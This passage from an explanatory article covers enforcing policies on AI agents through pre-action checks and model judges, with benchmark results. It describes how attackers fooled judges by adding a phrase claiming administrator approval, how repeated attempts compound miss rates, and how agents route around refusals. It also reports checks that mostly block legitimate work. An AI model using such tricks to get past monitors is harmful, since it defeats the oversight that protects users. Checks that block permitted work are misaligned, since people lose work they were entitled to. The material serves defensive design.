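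GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many trials gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five trials, up from 8%. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

The checks can also stop an agent from acting on a user's lies. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 trials, because the cancellation check relied on the database instead of the customer's story. Agents without the checks succeeded at most once.

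But the checks varied greatly in quality. The researchers compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it refused a change, while the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42 refusals. Of the five checks they considered, only the cancellation check lowered the success rate when it was removed. A good average result can therefore hide a check that mostly blocks legitimate work.

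A correct refusal doesn't always help. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted alternative. The researchers also tried checks on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden changes. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks. This drop could be due to chance, but a bug in one check had also blocked some valid retries.

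### What a check before each action can't enforce

Some policies are impossible for any engine to enforce at the moment of action. Ray proves that a check can enforce a policy without blocking permitted behaviour only if every violation happens at a definite step. The rule language must also be able to track the relevant history. The transfer cap qualifies because the violation is the transfer that would exceed the limit, and the engine can refuse it.

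A check that has to decide before an irreversible action can't enforce the policy "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes a payment, the check has no way to determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and none comes, the money can't be recovered. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy. Otherwise, the user could choose a stricter rule that the check can enforce, such as no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, though this still allows one unconfirmed payment.

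#### Judgments that can be wrong

A program can add up transfers exactly, but deciding whether an email contains private information takes judgment. If a model makes that decision, its errors limit how accurate the check can be. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate actions. Ray shows that every judge has a best achievable trade-off between these two kinds of error, and that adding more rules or models can't improve on it unless they bring new information.

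Small error rates also compound over repeated attempts. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability *β*, the chance that at least one of *H* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*. With a miss rate of 5%, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of success.

Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, some harmless and some malicious. When he set the thresholds so that each judge should miss no more than 5% of the malicious instructions, every judge had to block everything. With a target of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The judges were given only the text of the instruction, so a judge that was also given information about what the agent was doing might do better. Attackers can also raise miss rates by adding a short phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the action. This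 raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

For some policies, an imperfect judge is the best option. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) gives the example of preventing flattery, which nobody can define precisely enough for an exact rule. Baracaldo objects to soft enforcement, such as asking a model in its prompt not to touch a database, when an exact check is available.

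#### Agents respond to being blocked

To find out whether a check works, users have to run the agent with the check switched on. Recordings made without the check don't reliably show what the agent would do with it, because a refusal can lead the agent to try something else. Ray reran 389 AgentDojo tasks with and without a small model as the judge. The judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was present. A second judge prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present, so it may not have helped at all.

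### Turning written policy into rules

Most organisations already have policies written in ordinary prose, and vendors are starting to help translate them into policy languages. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* covers rules such as rate limits and required sequences of calls. A model can now write such rules in seconds, but its mistakes are hard to notice because the rules are usually valid and look reasonable.

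Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the robot. Of the actions the rules flagged, 95.6% were dangerous, but the rules flagged only 71% of the dangerous actions. *AgentSpec* dates from early 2025, so current models may do better.

Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's policy into Datalog ten times and tested each version on tasks that weren't used to build it. Only three versions matched the researchers' own policy, which completed every test run. The worst version completed 53% of the runs.

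Every version had passed the checks the researchers used while building it, including agreement with a second judgment on each recorded decision. In the most common error, the rules required a reason such as illness for every cancellation, although the written policy requires one only if the customer is relying on travel insurance. The checks missed this error in one version because the recordings used to build it contained only three cancellations, all of which broke the policy. Even a rule that refused every cancellation would have judged those three correctly. To catch the error, the recordings needed at least one cancellation that the rules should have allowed.

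One way to find such errors is to have a model translate the finished rule back into English, without access to the original, and compare the two texts. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this method on rules about who may access what. In 18 of the 31 errors that remained after translation, the model had recorded a permission or duty only as membership in a group. Translating back revealed 17 of these.

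Formal proof can't replace this comparison. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes both a policy program and the formal conditions it should meet, and a verifier then proves that the program meets them. If the model misunderstands the user's request in the same way both times, the proof still succeeds. In the paper's experiments, a model also extracts the program's inputs while the agent is running, so a program proven to cap transfers could still allow one that is too large if that model read $5,000 as $500.

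People make mistakes too, as the baggage check and many users' careless allow rules show. Even experts need time to write policies, and Sistla and colleagues point out that practical ones for SELinux, which controls access on Linux computers, took about five years to develop.

### Rules that no longer match the tools

Rules in a policy language can also stop working without warning. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about a tool's inputs or results can produce a rule that never matches and never reports an error. Suppose the bank renames its `transfer` tool `send_payment`. The trigger of `daily_cap` no longer matches any call, so the agent can send Bob any amount, even though the engine works as well as before and any proofs about it still hold.

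Automatic analysis can detect some rules that can never apply. Ray proves this for rules like the transfer cap, where totals only rise and the engine compares them only with fixed limits. If a language allows two counters that can also go down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every policy whether a rule can ever apply. Even where the analysis works, it examines the policy and not the bank's current list of tools, so it wouldn't detect the new name.

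A policy that refuses every action the rules don't permit would make the name change obvious, because the agent couldn't make payments. Such a policy takes more work at first, because the user has to list every permitted action.

A missing input can also keep a rule from matching. In FORGE's AgentDojo policy, one rule refuses certain messages to unapproved destinations. If the destination is missing, that rule has nothing to compare, so a second rule refuses the same kinds of messages in that case.

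The missing cap could be tested with a planted call like the one that tests a hook. In this case, the call would be a transfer of $501 to a dummy account. It would reveal the missing cap only if the agent makes it with its current tools. If the test replays a saved call to `transfer`, the engine will refuse it as before, and the test will pass even though `send_payment` has no limit.
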